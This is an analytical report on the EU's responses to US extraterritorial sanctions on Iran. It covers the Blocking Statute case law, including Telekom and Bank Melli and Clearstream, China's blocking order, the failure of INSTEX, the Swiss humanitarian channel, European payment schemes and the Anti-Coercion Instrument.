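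Member states hardly ever punished anyone for complying with US sanctions. The best-known case dates from 2007, before the Iran update, when the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans while an American investment firm was buying it. The Austrian government opened proceedings but dropped them after the bank obtained a US exemption and took the customers back. German authorities are not known to have fined any company under the statute.

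### One company's choice

The case of Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, shows the incentives most clearly. It supplied telephone and internet lines to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the bank had always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without the lines. Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts on 16 November 2018, eleven days after the sanctions returned. It also cancelled its contracts with at least four other companies in Germany that had links to Iran and were on the SDN list.

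About half of Deutsche Telekom's revenue came from the United States. The table compares what the group stood to lose on each side, using assumed figures for the profit on the contracts and its US profit margin.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly profit on the Bank Melli contracts (assumed) | €50,000 |
| Maximum German fine for complying with US sanctions | €500,000 |
| Deutsche Telekom's US revenue in 2018 | About €36 billion |
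| One year's US profit, at an assumed margin of 10% | €3.6 billion |

If Telekom were certain to receive the maximum fine for cancelling, keeping the contracts for another year would be worth €550,000. Telekom would still do better to cancel if it saw more than about a one in 6,500 chance that keeping Bank Melli as a customer would cost it a year's US profit. With a more realistic 1% chance of the fine, keeping the contracts would be worth only €55,000, and the threshold would fall to about one in 65,000.

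Larger fines could change the result. Suppose Deutsche Telekom put the chance of losing a year's US profit at one in 1,000, an expected loss of €3.6 million. If the chance of punishment were 1%, the fine would have to reach about €355 million before Telekom kept the contracts. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Telekom would be about €3 billion. A fine that large would be enough to make Telekom keep the contracts, but the EU would be threatening ruinous losses to a company it was trying to protect from US pressure.

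The actual danger to Telekom may have been small. Bank Melli did not argue that any US authority had ordered the cancellation, and the US government had little reason to damage a major American mobile network over phone lines in Germany. But Deutsche Telekom needed US approval for its subsidiary T-Mobile US to merge with Sprint, a rival network, and officials could have delayed that approval without imposing any sanction. The judgment contains no evidence linking the merger to the cancellation, but a company with so much business in the United States has many reasons to avoid conflict with the US government.

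### Bank Melli and the burden of proof

A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the contractual notice periods ended, the last in January 2021. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating reasons. Bank Melli appealed, arguing that fear of US sanctions was Telekom's only motive, and the appeals court asked the EU's top court how to interpret Article 5.

German courts had disagreed about whether the ban in Article 5 applied. The appeals court in Cologne held in February 2020 that it did not apply unless an American authority had ordered the company to act. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading on 21 December 2021. Article 5 covers any requirement based on the listed laws, "including requests of foreign courts", so court orders are only one example. The ban would also achieve little if it depended on an order, because US sanctions can work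 through the threat of penalties alone, as the *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan* (2021), written to advise the judges, argued.

The court held that a company may end a contract with someone on the SDN list without giving a reason. German law would normally require the customer to prove that the reason was unlawful, but the customer rarely has access to the company's internal papers. The court therefore ruled that if the available evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with US sanctions, the company must prove that it was not. Telekom had cancelled five customers' contracts within two weeks of the sanctions' return, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

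German law makes a cancellation void if it breaks a statutory ban, so Telekom might have had to keep serving the bank. The court accepted this remedy but limited it because EU law protects the freedom to run a business. National judges must weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the company's losses. They may also hold it against a company if it never asked the Commission for authorisation, as Telekom apparently had not.

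Reuters' *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high* (2021) presented the ruling as a way for companies to leave Iran deals. It may be one for companies that sell a great deal to America, since the more Washington can harm a company, the stronger the company's argument that obeying the statute would be disproportionate. But the argument is weaker if the company has not sought authorisation or has few American sales. The ruling thus gave customers a better chance in court while leaving the most exposed companies a defence.

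When the case returned to Hamburg, the appeals court ruled against Telekom in October 2022. It considered only what Telekom had believed and treated as irrelevant whether US law prohibited the service. German scholars objected that the court was punishing a state of mind, and that nobody can comply with a sanction that does not apply. But the Hamburg approach suits cases of overcompliance.

### Permission to obey US sanctions

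The Commission judges applications by criteria it adopted in August 2018. They include an open US investigation of the company, an earlier settlement with US authorities, a parent or subsidiary in the United States, and losses that could threaten the company's survival. The Commission can also consider harm to the EU's financial stability. An applicant need not meet every criterion. The exposure to the United States that gives Washington leverage over a company is therefore also a reason for the Commission to let it comply.

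The best-known applicant is Clearstream Banking, Germany's only central securities depository, which holds bonds and shares for other financial institutions. Its Luxembourg sister company paid about $152 million in 2014 to settle an OFAC case over Iranian securities. The Commission allowed Clearstream to withhold dividends from IFIC, a German company on the SDN list, and IFIC challenged the decision in Case T-8/21.

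IFIC lost before the EU's General Court in July 2023. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), the judges found that the Commission need not consider the interests of the company under sanctions, hear it before deciding, or look for a less harmful solution. Under the ruling, an authorisation took effect only from the date the Commission granted it, so Clearstream could still be liable for what it had withheld before then.

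Case T-518/23 narrowed even that exposure. Middle East Bank, a private Iranian bank with a branch in Munich, held bonds through Clearstream. The United States put the bank on the SDN list in 2018 and extended secondary sanctions to it in October 2020. Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025) explains that Clearstream blocked the bonds and did not carry out a January 2020 sell order. Clearstream applied for authorisation in February 2021, but the Commission took more than two years to decide, for policy reasons unrelated to Clearstream. In April 2023 it granted the authorisation, backdated to the application date. In June 2024 it renewed the authorisation, backdated to the expiry of the first.

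Middle East Bank argued that the Commission could not make past conduct lawful, and pointed to guidance telling applicants to obey the statute while they waited. The General Court dismissed the case on 10 December 2025. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), a decision may exceptionally apply to the past if its purpose requires this and it respects people's legitimate expectations. The Commission had given sufficient reasons, and nothing in the guidance excluded backdating.

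The judges also refused to make the Commission decide which of the bank's transactions US law prohibited. Middle East Bank said it used the money only for humanitarian trade, which US sanctions exempt. The court answered that the permission covered only what US law required, so exempt transactions fell outside it. In practice, Clearstream must initially decide which transactions are exempt, and it has good reason to be cautious.

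In 2023, an appeals court in Frankfurt had already considered it disproportionate to enforce the ban while an application was pending, unless the case for enforcement was clearly stronger than the company's likely losses. The case went on to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Critics objected that the regulation does not suspend the ban while an application is pending. Because permission can also be backdated, a large financial institution that applies promptly now runs much less risk under European law than the text of Article 5 suggests.

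### Contracts in national courts

Customers have still won cases, usually against companies that had not sought permission. Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance* describes one from June 2025. A German citizen of Iranian descent had used the same bank for more than 30 years when OFAC listed him in 2020. The bank closed all his accounts that November. The Frankfurt appeals court inferred from the short time between the listing and the closures that the bank had acted because of the listing, and held that the bank owed him compensation.

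After an American investment firm bought Exact, a Dutch software company, Exact tried to end the licence of a customer selling to Cuba because of the US embargo. In 2019, a court in The Hague ordered Exact to keep performing the contract. Both cases concerned services that a European court could easily order a company to continue, without needing a third company's cooperation. An order to ship machinery to Iran would be less effective if no bank would accept the payment and no insurer would cover the cargo.

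Contracts can also allocate the risk in advance. In 2018 the High Court in London considered an insurance claim for a stolen cargo of steel that had been bound for Iran. The marine policy released the insurers from paying if payment would expose them to sanctions. The judge held that this clause applied only if US law prohibited the payment, not if there was merely a risk of sanctions. US law did not prohibit it before the transition period ended that November. In the judge's view, an insurer relying on such a clause would probably be carrying out its contract, not complying with a foreign law. On that reasoning, companies could avoid breaching the statute by including similar clauses in their contracts, though the Court of Justice's later emphasis on motive makes it less certain that EU courts would agree.

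### Is the statute worth keeping?

There is strong evidence that the Blocking Statute failed in its main purpose. It did not persuade large companies to remain in Iran, and governments scarcely tried to enforce it. It may even have discouraged some trade, because a company that has begun business with Iran may break EU law if it leaves in response to US threats. A cautious company can avoid that risk by never signing a contract. The statute also gives managers a reason not to put their motives in writing, so the Commission learns less about the pressure on European business than the reporting duty was meant to ensure.

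Defenders of the Blocking Statute can point to the contract cases. Telekom had to keep Bank Melli's lines open, and the Frankfurt customer became entitled to compensation. The threat of such lawsuits may also stop some banks from dropping customers as soon as a name appears on a US list, although this deterrence leaves no court record when it works. But the winners have mostly been people and companies on the SDN list, while the statute's main purpose was to protect European traders. The General Court says that the interests of listed parties do not count when the Commission authorises compliance.

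A European company can also invoke the statute in an American court. When the heir to a Cuban property sued the Spanish hotel group Iberostar in Florida under Title III of Helms-Burton, Iberostar said it needed the Commission's permission to defend itself and risked a fine of up to €600,000 in Spain without it. The Florida court paused the case in 2020. An appeals court ended the pause in November 2022, after the Commission had gone more than two years without deciding on the request. The argument would carry less weight with OFAC, which can put a company on the SDN list without first winning a lawsuit.

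The Blocking Statute's bargaining value is harder to judge. The EU could offer to withdraw it in exchange for US waivers, much as it offered to suspend its WTO case in 1997. In 2018 the prospect of an updated statute did not secure the exemptions that European governments requested. Italy and Greece received temporary permission to import Iranian oil, but so did China, India and four other buyers, when Washington wanted to keep oil prices from rising. The statute also makes clear that the EU considers the US measures unlawful, so its silence cannot be taken as consent. This helps preserve a legal position but does not reduce anyone's exposure to the dollar.

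On balance, the contract argument has the best support, but it covers only a small part of what the EU set out to do. The statute works best when a customer in Europe needs a service from a European company with few American sales.

### The reform and the return of UN sanctions

In January 2021 the European Commission announced that it would consider changing the statute to deter foreign sanctions more effectively and reduce compliance costs for business. It published an initial assessment in August and consulted the public from 9 September to 4 November. The Commission lists no later step. The reform's two aims conflicted. Higher fines or stricter limits on authorisation would make the ban more credible but increase the pressure on companies, while faster authorisations would help companies but allow more compliance with US law. Neither change would affect the dollar's role.

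Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made it more awkward for the EU to oppose US extraterritorial sanctions, because the EU was coordinating its own sanctions with Washington and needed foreign companies to respect them. The EU also created a separate law against economic coercion, which allowed it to penalize a foreign government instead of a European company.

The EU's aims in Iran then changed. The UN resolution that endorsed the nuclear deal allowed a participant to restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto. France, Germany and the UK started this procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the deal. The UN sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their validity. On 29 September the EU also restored its own sanctions, which again banned imports of Iranian oil and gas, restricted exports of energy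 equipment, and froze the assets of Iran's central bank and major commercial banks.

For that business, the conflict the statute addressed has largely disappeared. A European refinery that refuses Iranian crude is now obeying EU law, and a German bank must freeze the accounts of an Iranian bank on the EU list. The statute still matters for trade that the EU permits, such as food and many consumer goods, and for disputes over earlier conduct. It also still covers US sanctions on Cuba. Its annex does not include the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, though the Commission could add them by delegated act.

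### China's blocking rules

China adopted blocking rules in January 2021 that resemble the EU statute but give the government more control over when they apply. The EU ban automatically covers every law in the annex, while China's commerce ministry examines a foreign measure and decides whether to issue an order against it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), the rules chiefly concern foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries, as secondary sanctions do.

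The ministry issued its first order after more than five years, on 2 May 2026. It concerned five independent refineries that OFAC had put on the SDN list since March 2025 for allegedly buying and refining Iranian oil. The order took effect at once. Zhong's *Beijing hits back at US sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026) reports that it named the two executive orders behind the US measures. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order binds Chinese citizens and companies, foreigners in China, and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. The ministry can issue warnings, order corrections or impose fines, but the rules don't set amounts for the fines.

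A bank in Shanghai may now break Chinese law if it freezes a refinery's account, and may lose access to dollars if it handles the refinery's payments. Telekom faced essentially the same problem, and China offers a similar exemption to companies that would suffer exceptional hardship by obeying its order, Fortune (2026) reports. But the refineries are less exposed than the European companies that left Iran. They depend less on the American financial system than China's large state refiners do, and their banks can use yuan transactions that US authorities find harder to see. They had also been buying Iranian oil despite the sanctions for some time, so the order supported existing trade, whereas the EU was trying to preserve trade by companies that were preparing to leave.

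A separate Chinese law against foreign sanctions, passed in June 2021, also allows private lawsuits. Morrison Foerster describes two brought by Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company. In 2023 Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American correspondent banks to pay a Hong Kong oil supplier. The transfers never arrived, and OFAC later listed the supplier as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In February and March 2026 Haiyue sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the money plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster wrote. If Haiyue wins, an American bank's Chinese subsidiary would have to pay because the bank obeyed American law. No European court has ordered a US bank to make such a payment over the Iran sanctions.

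A government that can hurt American banks also has more to bargain with than one that mainly fines its own companies. After visiting China in May 2026, Trump indicated he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries. The two governments were negotiating many other subjects, so the blocking order may have had little to do with his thinking.

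## INSTEX and the search for payments outside US reach

The Blocking Statute barred companies from obeying US sanctions, but banks still refused to handle payments for trade with Iran. In January 2019 France, Germany and the UK set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a state-owned company in Paris, to let companies trade without sending money across the border. It would offset what European importers owed Iranian companies against what Iranian importers owed European ones. INSTEX completed one sale, worth about €500,000, before its owners closed it in 2023.

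### Offsetting the debts of four companies

Suppose a German drugmaker sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital supplier in Tehran, and an Iranian exporter sells €1 million of pistachios to a Dutch food company. Normally, each buyer would send money abroad through its bank. Under the arrangement Aftalion describes in *INSTEX, a Game Changer?*, the Dutch company pays its €1 million to INSTEX, which passes it to the German drugmaker. The hospital supplier pays the equivalent in rials to the Special Trade and Finance Instrument (STFI), a company Iran created as INSTEX's counterpart. STFI then pays the pistachio exporter, so no money moves between Europe and Iran.

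This offsetting of debts, called netting, avoids dollar clearing. The drugmaker's bank receives its money from a company owned by European governments instead of from Iran, but the threat of secondary sanctions remains.

The books balance only if Iran sells enough to Europe. The table shows what happens if the Dutch company buys only €200,000 of pistachios.

| | Balanced trade | Low Iranian sales |
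|---|---|---|
| German medicine sold to Iran | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Iranian pistachios sold to the Netherlands | €1,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Euros INSTEX can pay the drugmaker | €1,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Drugmaker's unpaid bill | €0 | €800,000 |
| Value of rials left over at STFI | €0 | €800,000 |

The hospital supplier has paid in full, but the drugmaker cannot use rials held in Tehran. INSTEX has to find €800,000 elsewhere or wait until Iran sells more to Europe.

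Actual trade was even less balanced. In the first 11 months of 2017, according to figures Aftalion cites, Europe exported €851 million of medicine to Iran and imported €27 million, enough to pay for about 3% of the exports. Trade in food was roughly even, so it could not fill the gap, but oil could have. At an assumed €55 a barrel, a supertanker carrying two million barrels would bring in €110 million, enough to pay for about six weeks of medicine exports at the 2017 rate. The German broadcaster DW reported in early 2020 that, without oil, Iran had little to sell that US sanctions allowed except carpets, pistachios and some other farm products.

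### From oil to a single sale of medicine

The original plan for INSTEX included oil. In August 2018, the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, and the French, German and British foreign ministers promised to preserve Iran's oil and gas exports and its financial channels. In September, Iran and the other remaining parties to the nuclear deal welcomed a European proposal for a company to handle payments for Iranian exports "including oil", according to Responsible Statecraft's *EU's INSTEX transaction offers glimmer of hope but unlikely to satisfy Iran*. European governments then narrowed the plan to trade that US sanctions did not penalize, and later to humanitarian goods. On 31 January 2019, France, Germany and Britain announced INSTEX, which was to start with food, medicine and medical equipment.

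In May 2019 Washington ended its temporary waivers for importers of Iranian oil. In late June Mogherini announced that INSTEX was processing its first transactions, but Aftalion found that buyers and sellers had only expressed interest. In July Mogherini said that the shareholders were still discussing whether INSTEX would handle oil. Richard Nephew, a former Iran director at the US National Security Council, told Aftalion that nobody intended to include oil.

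Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden announced in November 2019 that they would become shareholders, a decision the founders welcomed in the UK government's *Iran and INSTEX*. Spain also joined. According to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, the new members' money paid for the company's first proper team, led by the former German diplomat Michael Bock. In March 2020, 14 months after its incorporation, INSTEX completed its only transaction, the sale of about €500,000 of medication for blood treatment.

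From 2021 the managers sought a French banking licence, with the board's provisional approval, but the effort stopped in early 2022. The board decided at the end of January 2023 to liquidate the company, and the ten shareholder governments voted to dissolve it on 9 March.

### Why INSTEX failed

The shareholders blamed Iran. In *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (UK government, 2023), the three founders said that European exporters wanted to use the company, but that Iran had agreed to one transaction and deliberately blocked later proposals. Bourse & Bazaar, whose author co-wrote the first public paper in favour of such a company, mostly blames Europe but gives this account some support. STFI, INSTEX's Iranian counterpart, did not fully cooperate, and INSTEX could not reliably match payments without it.

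*Europe Dissolves INSTEX Mechanism For Trade With Iran* (Iran International, 2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry replied that European governments had lacked "serious will" and that Tehran had never counted on INSTEX because it traded through other channels. This reply is consistent with the charge that Iran turned down further deals. Iranian obstruction is therefore the most likely direct reason no second sale took place, but only part of the reason the first took so long. A source at INSTEX told DW that both sides distrusted each other, that Iran had to settle the details with three governments, and that Iran wanted a promise of further sales.

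The founders also said they were closing the company for "exclusively commercial reasons". AP (2023) noted that the decision came after Iran had suppressed protests and supplied drones to Russia. These events made INSTEX harder to defend politically, but by then it had gone almost three years without a sale.

Iran had less reason to cooperate once the plan excluded oil, its largest source of revenue. An Iranian official told Aftalion that the government appreciated Europe's political support but needed financial results. Still, the lack of oil cannot explain why INSTEX completed only one sale. Europe bought €27 million of Iranian medicine in those 11 months of 2017. If importers had paid for it through INSTEX, the money would have covered 54 sales of the size completed in March 2020, and food imports could have covered more.

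Banks' fear of US penalties explains why Europe needed INSTEX, but it is a weaker explanation for why INSTEX failed. A German official told Aftalion that the three governments had tried to convince banks that humanitarian trade was safe, but could not promise them protection from American retaliation. Netting removed the payment from Iran that worried the banks, and the official said several companies wanted to use it. Companies with large American sales still had their own reasons to avoid INSTEX. Nephew thought the big European oil companies would never risk the American market to buy Iranian crude.

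American threats had their greatest effect before INSTEX handled any money. Responsible Statecraft, which favoured a stronger European challenge to the sanctions, links the plan's narrowing to US warnings that companies bartering with Iran would lose access to American markets. Washington also warned that it would sanction any Iranian counterpart to INSTEX and that this would expose INSTEX's European users. DW reported that the Treasury wrote to INSTEX's president in May 2019 that breaching US sanctions could lead to exclusion from the American financial system. The first managing director, Per Fischer, left over concerns about his association with a company that American officials had portrayed as a way to break sanctions. But US law already exempted the humanitarian trade that remained, so the threats explain INSTEX's small scope more directly than they explain its failure to use that scope.

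European governments gave INSTEX little practical support. Bourse & Bazaar reports that foreign ministries at first gave the work to officials on their Iran desks, who knew little about how the trade worked and were often very junior. Finance ministries and central banks often resisted requests for help. A year after the launch, Michael Tockuss of the German-Iranian Chamber of Commerce told DW that he could not even give interested companies a phone number for INSTEX. An EU official admitted to Aftalion that the company was primarily a political gesture, and Nephew said its staff had "an impossible mandate".

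The governments also never provided the euros needed to cover the trade gap. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a $15 billion credit line for Iran, as an advance on future oil sales, but made it conditional on US approval. Officials also considered using the overflight fees that airlines owed Iran but had stopped paying. Financing the whole medicine trade at 2017 levels would have meant lending Iran about €824 million in less than a year, and Iran could have repaid it only by selling oil that US sanctions kept out of Europe. Finance ministries therefore had financial as well as diplomatic reasons to refuse, but a few dozen small sales would not have required such a loan.

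The most plausible account combines these causes. American threats took oil out of the plan, and European governments did not replace the lost revenue, so Iran saw little to gain from making the company work. More European money might not have secured Iran's cooperation, because the offer would still have covered only goods that US sanctions allowed.

INSTEX may have delayed Iran's breach of the nuclear deal's limits. Nephew considered it a moderately successful delaying tactic, because Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before exceeding them. The Iranian official denied that INSTEX had influenced the timing, and for more than half of that year the company existed only as a proposal.

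China did more for Iran because it kept buying oil, partly through Malaysia so that it could deny ignoring US sanctions, according to the Dutch research institute Clingendael. China's officially recorded trade with Iran still fell from $3–3.5 billion in June and July 2018 to $2 billion in the same months of 2019. Unlike China, Europe lacked refiners willing to take the oil, and a payment company could not have supplied them.

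### The Swiss channel

Switzerland dealt with the banks' fear by getting US approval. From late 2018 it negotiated the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement with US and Iranian authorities and with selected Swiss banks and companies. According to the Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect* (2020), companies in Switzerland that export food, medicine or medical equipment to Iran, and their banks, give Swiss officials detailed information about their Iranian partners and transactions. The officials check this information and share it with the US Treasury, which assures the banks that US law allows them to process the payments. The exporter is then paid through a Swiss bank, so no European company has to buy Iranian goods of equal value.

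A trial of the Swiss humanitarian channel with Iran in January 2020 covered €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs from Novartis, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss humanitarian channel with Iran open for business*. That was more than four times the value of INSTEX's only sale. The Treasury declared the channel ready on 27 February and invited other governments to propose similar ones (*United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement*, U.S. Treasury, 2020). It also licensed certain humanitarian transactions involving Iran's central bank, Crisis Group noted. The first regular transaction followed in July, Swissinfo reported. A Swiss official said in Economic Ideal's *Corona vaccine transactions can be conducted through SHTA if needed* (2021) that the channel was still working.

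Iran accepted Swiss medicine in the same year that, by the European account, it began to block INSTEX's sales. It therefore probably objected to INSTEX and the politics around it, not to special channels for medicine in general. The Swiss banks' participation also suggests that a direct assurance from the Treasury can calm banks' fears in a way that European governments could not. Even with American approval, almost five months passed between the Treasury's announcement and the first regular sale, so some of INSTEX's delay may have come from the ordinary difficulty of setting up trade with Iran.

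The Swiss arrangement gave exporters a safer way to sell medicine, but it left Washington in control of the channel. The US Treasury sees who is trading with whom and could withdraw its assurances. Such a channel also could not carry trade that the United States wants to stop, such as the oil that Europe originally planned to include.

### The digital euro and European payment schemes

More recent European projects mainly concern everyday purchases. The American companies Visa and Mastercard processed 47% of the value of card payments in the euro area in 2025, according to Birchall's *Visa and Mastercard handle nearly half of Europe's card payments* (2026). Fifteen of the area's 21 countries have no domestic digital payment scheme. In the UK, 95% of card transactions use the two companies' systems. If Washington ordered both to stop serving a European country, many customers there could not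 pay by card.

The European Central Bank (ECB) wants to issue a digital euro, an electronic form of cash that people could use in shops, online and without an internet connection. One stated aim of the draft law is to reduce reliance on non-European payment companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle as EU seeks to break free* (2026). Critics worry that customers would move their savings out of commercial banks and that authorities could monitor purchases. The law firm Freshfields notes that some also doubt the need for a public system where private companies already provide the service.

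EU governments agreed their position on the digital euro law in December 2025. The European Parliament adopted its own on 9 July 2026 by 416 votes to 169 (Bonini, 2026), and negotiations on a final text began that month. The EU institutions have pledged to agree on the text by the end of 2026, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026).

The ECB published its *Digital euro progress report* (2026) on 2 December. The bank plans a pilot with 36 payment providers, starting in the second half of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The pilot will last 12 months. Its users will be staff at the ECB and 19 national central banks, and the test currency will not be legal tender. The ECB aims to launch the digital euro in 2029. Shops would then have to accept it, and banks would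 have to offer it.

Private schemes could reduce the dependence sooner. In February 2026 five payment groups agreed to connect their systems. They described this as a step towards European payment sovereignty in EMPSA's *Bancomat, Bizum, EPI, SIBS and Vipps MobilePay Sign MoU* (2026). One of the five, the European Payments Initiative (EPI), runs the app Wero. In September the groups founded the Madrid-based European Network for Payments, which will start operating in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *European payment groups to launch Madrid-based EPN network in 2027*. Their services have 130 million users in 13 countries, as Hesse reports in *Wero wird Teil eines riesigen europäischen Bezahlnetzes* (2026).

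The network will first handle transfers between individuals and later add online and shop purchases, Alves explains in *MB Way, Bizum, Wero e Vipps MobilePay vão ligar-se numa rede europeia* (2026). Some members are already moving into shops. In July, Spanish banks introduced contactless payments directly between bank accounts, PYMNTS reports in *Spanish Banks Launch in-Store Contactless Payment System* (2026). Wero plans to expand into shops in several countries from 2027, Hesse writes in *Wero plant den nächsten Schritt beim Bezahlen in Europa* (2026).

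### Retail payments and trade finance

A Portuguese shopper needs a working card or phone app, but a German company selling pumps to Iran needs an insurer, a shipping line, and a bank that will accept a large payment from abroad and often guarantee it before the goods arrive. European banks refused to handle such sales even in euros because they feared secondary sanctions, and they would have the same reason to refuse digital euros. Those banks would also supply digital euros to the public, and they hold the accounts that the private schemes move money between.

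The ECB has separate plans for payments between financial institutions. In a February 2026 speech, the ECB said it aimed to launch a system called Pontes in the third quarter of that year. Pontes would use central bank money to settle trades recorded on distributed ledgers, which are databases that several institutions share. A longer-term project, Appia, concerns the wider market for such trades. The ECB wants to keep non-European settlement services from taking over this market. Both projects could make European finance less dependent on foreign infrastructure, but neither would make a bank with American business willing to serve a customer under US sanctions.

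The bank that INSTEX's managers wanted to create would have been more useful for that purpose. A state-owned bank with no American customers could process payments that commercial banks refuse, and governments could lend it euros when trade did not balance. Bourse & Bazaar argues that it could also have handled food and medicine payments for countries under Europe's own sanctions, such as Russia. But its customers would have to manage without the American market, and its owners would have to accept that OFAC might put the bank on the SDN list. It also could do little business with Iran now that EU sanctions are back in force.

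If European shops could operate without Visa and Mastercard, Washington would have one less way to retaliate against European tariffs or other penalties. But Radi El Haj, whose payments technology company RS2 is taking part in the digital euro pilot, told Birchall that Europe could not easily replace a big card network overnight. The new apps also run largely on phones with Apple or Google software, so many purchases would still involve an American company. The UK, which is outside the euro area and depends even more on the two card networks, would gain little from the digital euro.

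## How the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 works

The Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), an EU regulation in force since 27 December 2023, allows the EU to penalize the United States economically, which neither the Blocking Statute nor INSTEX did. If a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a policy on the EU or one of its members, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts and other restrictions.

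### Why the EU wanted to be able to retaliate

During President Trump's first term, France and several other European countries planned taxes on digital services, which would fall mainly on large American companies. Washington threatened import duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government act against foreign policies it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. These threats helped start the debate about an anti-coercion law, according to Szczepański's 2024 briefing for the European Parliament, *EU anti-coercion instrument*. The Biden administration renewed the threat but preferred a negotiated solution, according to *Measured response*, a 2021 report by the think tank ECFR. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* also traces the idea for the law to American steel tariffs and to threatened sanctions on European companies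 building Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

A blocking law cannot help against a tariff, because an exporter cannot ignore a foreign customs service. WTO panels offered only partial help. They can decide whether a duty breaks trade rules, but not whether a government may use it to stop France from imposing a tax. They are also slow, and ECFR pointed out that a threatened government may have only a few days to decide whether to give way. France could not retaliate with its own tariffs, because the EU controls trade policy for all its members.

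China's pressure on Lithuania revealed another gap. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". On 1 December Lithuania disappeared from the list of countries in China's customs system, so its exporters could not file their paperwork. It reappeared a week later, but Chinese customs still did not clear the goods. China also began blocking products from other EU countries that contained Lithuanian parts, while denying it had ordered any boycott. One forecast put the possible loss at 0.6% of Lithuania's GDP in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023.

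The Commission had already promised by February 2021 to propose the ACI, before this dispute began, although the German Marshall Fund calls the dispute the law's immediate catalyst. Lithuania's experience is better evidence of why the law had to cover undeclared as well as official measures.

Szczepański cites reports that Estonia, Finland and Italy questioned the need for the instrument, while France and Germany broadly supported it. Researchers at the Swedish National China Centre expected Beijing to accept European penalties rather than give way on matters it considered vital. They suggested compensating the victims of coercion to reduce the pressure on them to comply.

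The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) would have let the Commission decide alone whether coercion existed. The Commission could also have imposed urgent measures before national governments voted and later added new types of measure to the list. Governments removed all three powers during the negotiations, giving the Council the decision on whether coercion exists and limiting the urgent procedure to changing or suspending measures already in place. They also tried to drop procurement bans and export controls, but both stayed in the final text. The European Parliament obtained deadlines and a full public list of measures. It approved the final text by 578 votes to 24 in October 2023, according to Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*.

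### What counts as economic coercion

Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), a foreign country uses coercion when it takes or threatens steps that affect trade or investment in order to push the EU or one of its members into taking, altering, dropping or avoiding "a particular act", and so interferes with "legitimate sovereign choices". The EU or member state's act can be a law, a decision or a public statement of position. The foreign measure can be a failure to act, such as leaving a licence application unanswered.

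The Commission and the Council must also consider how severe and lasting the measure is, whether the country has repeatedly applied such pressure, and how far the measure intrudes on European sovereignty. They also consider whether the country is pursuing an internationally recognized concern, such as human rights or the climate, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The preamble limits the law to measures with a sufficiently serious impact and to credible threats.

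Suppose Washington imposes a 25% duty on French wine until France repeals its digital tax. The definition clearly covers this duty, because it affects trade and Washington is using it to demand a change in French law. The United States could reply that the tax discriminates against American companies and that Washington had tried to negotiate, and the EU would have to take these arguments into account. Experts disagree about how much damage the duty must do. The German Marshall Fund thinks a measure can qualify even if its immediate commercial effect is small. The law professors Freya Baetens and Marco Bronckers, whom Szczepański cites, expect only grave cases to lead to action.

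If Washington imposed a 25% duty on steel to keep American mills open, the duty would not meet the ACI's definition of economic coercion, however much it cost European producers, because it would come with no demand. The EU would have to use its other trade laws. The duty could count as coercion if Washington later offered to remove it in return for weaker European rules on online platforms. American officials may have both aims from the start, so the EU would need evidence of what they wanted. The steel tariffs that helped inspire the ACI might not have met its definition.

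The regulation does not mention secondary sanctions. Agence Europe's *EU wants to deter and sanction coercive practices by third countries* quoted an EU source who said that extraterritorial sanctions could fall under the proposed definition, "but sometimes they don't". Whether they do depends largely on whose behaviour the sanctions are meant to change. If OFAC threatens to list a German bank for handling Iranian payments, the US government can say that it only wants the bank to stop and that Germany need not change any law. The Commission's impact assessment made a similar distinction, under which the ACI would cover sanctions against the EU or its members and a reformed Blocking Statute would deal with pressure on companies. The Commission never completed that reform.

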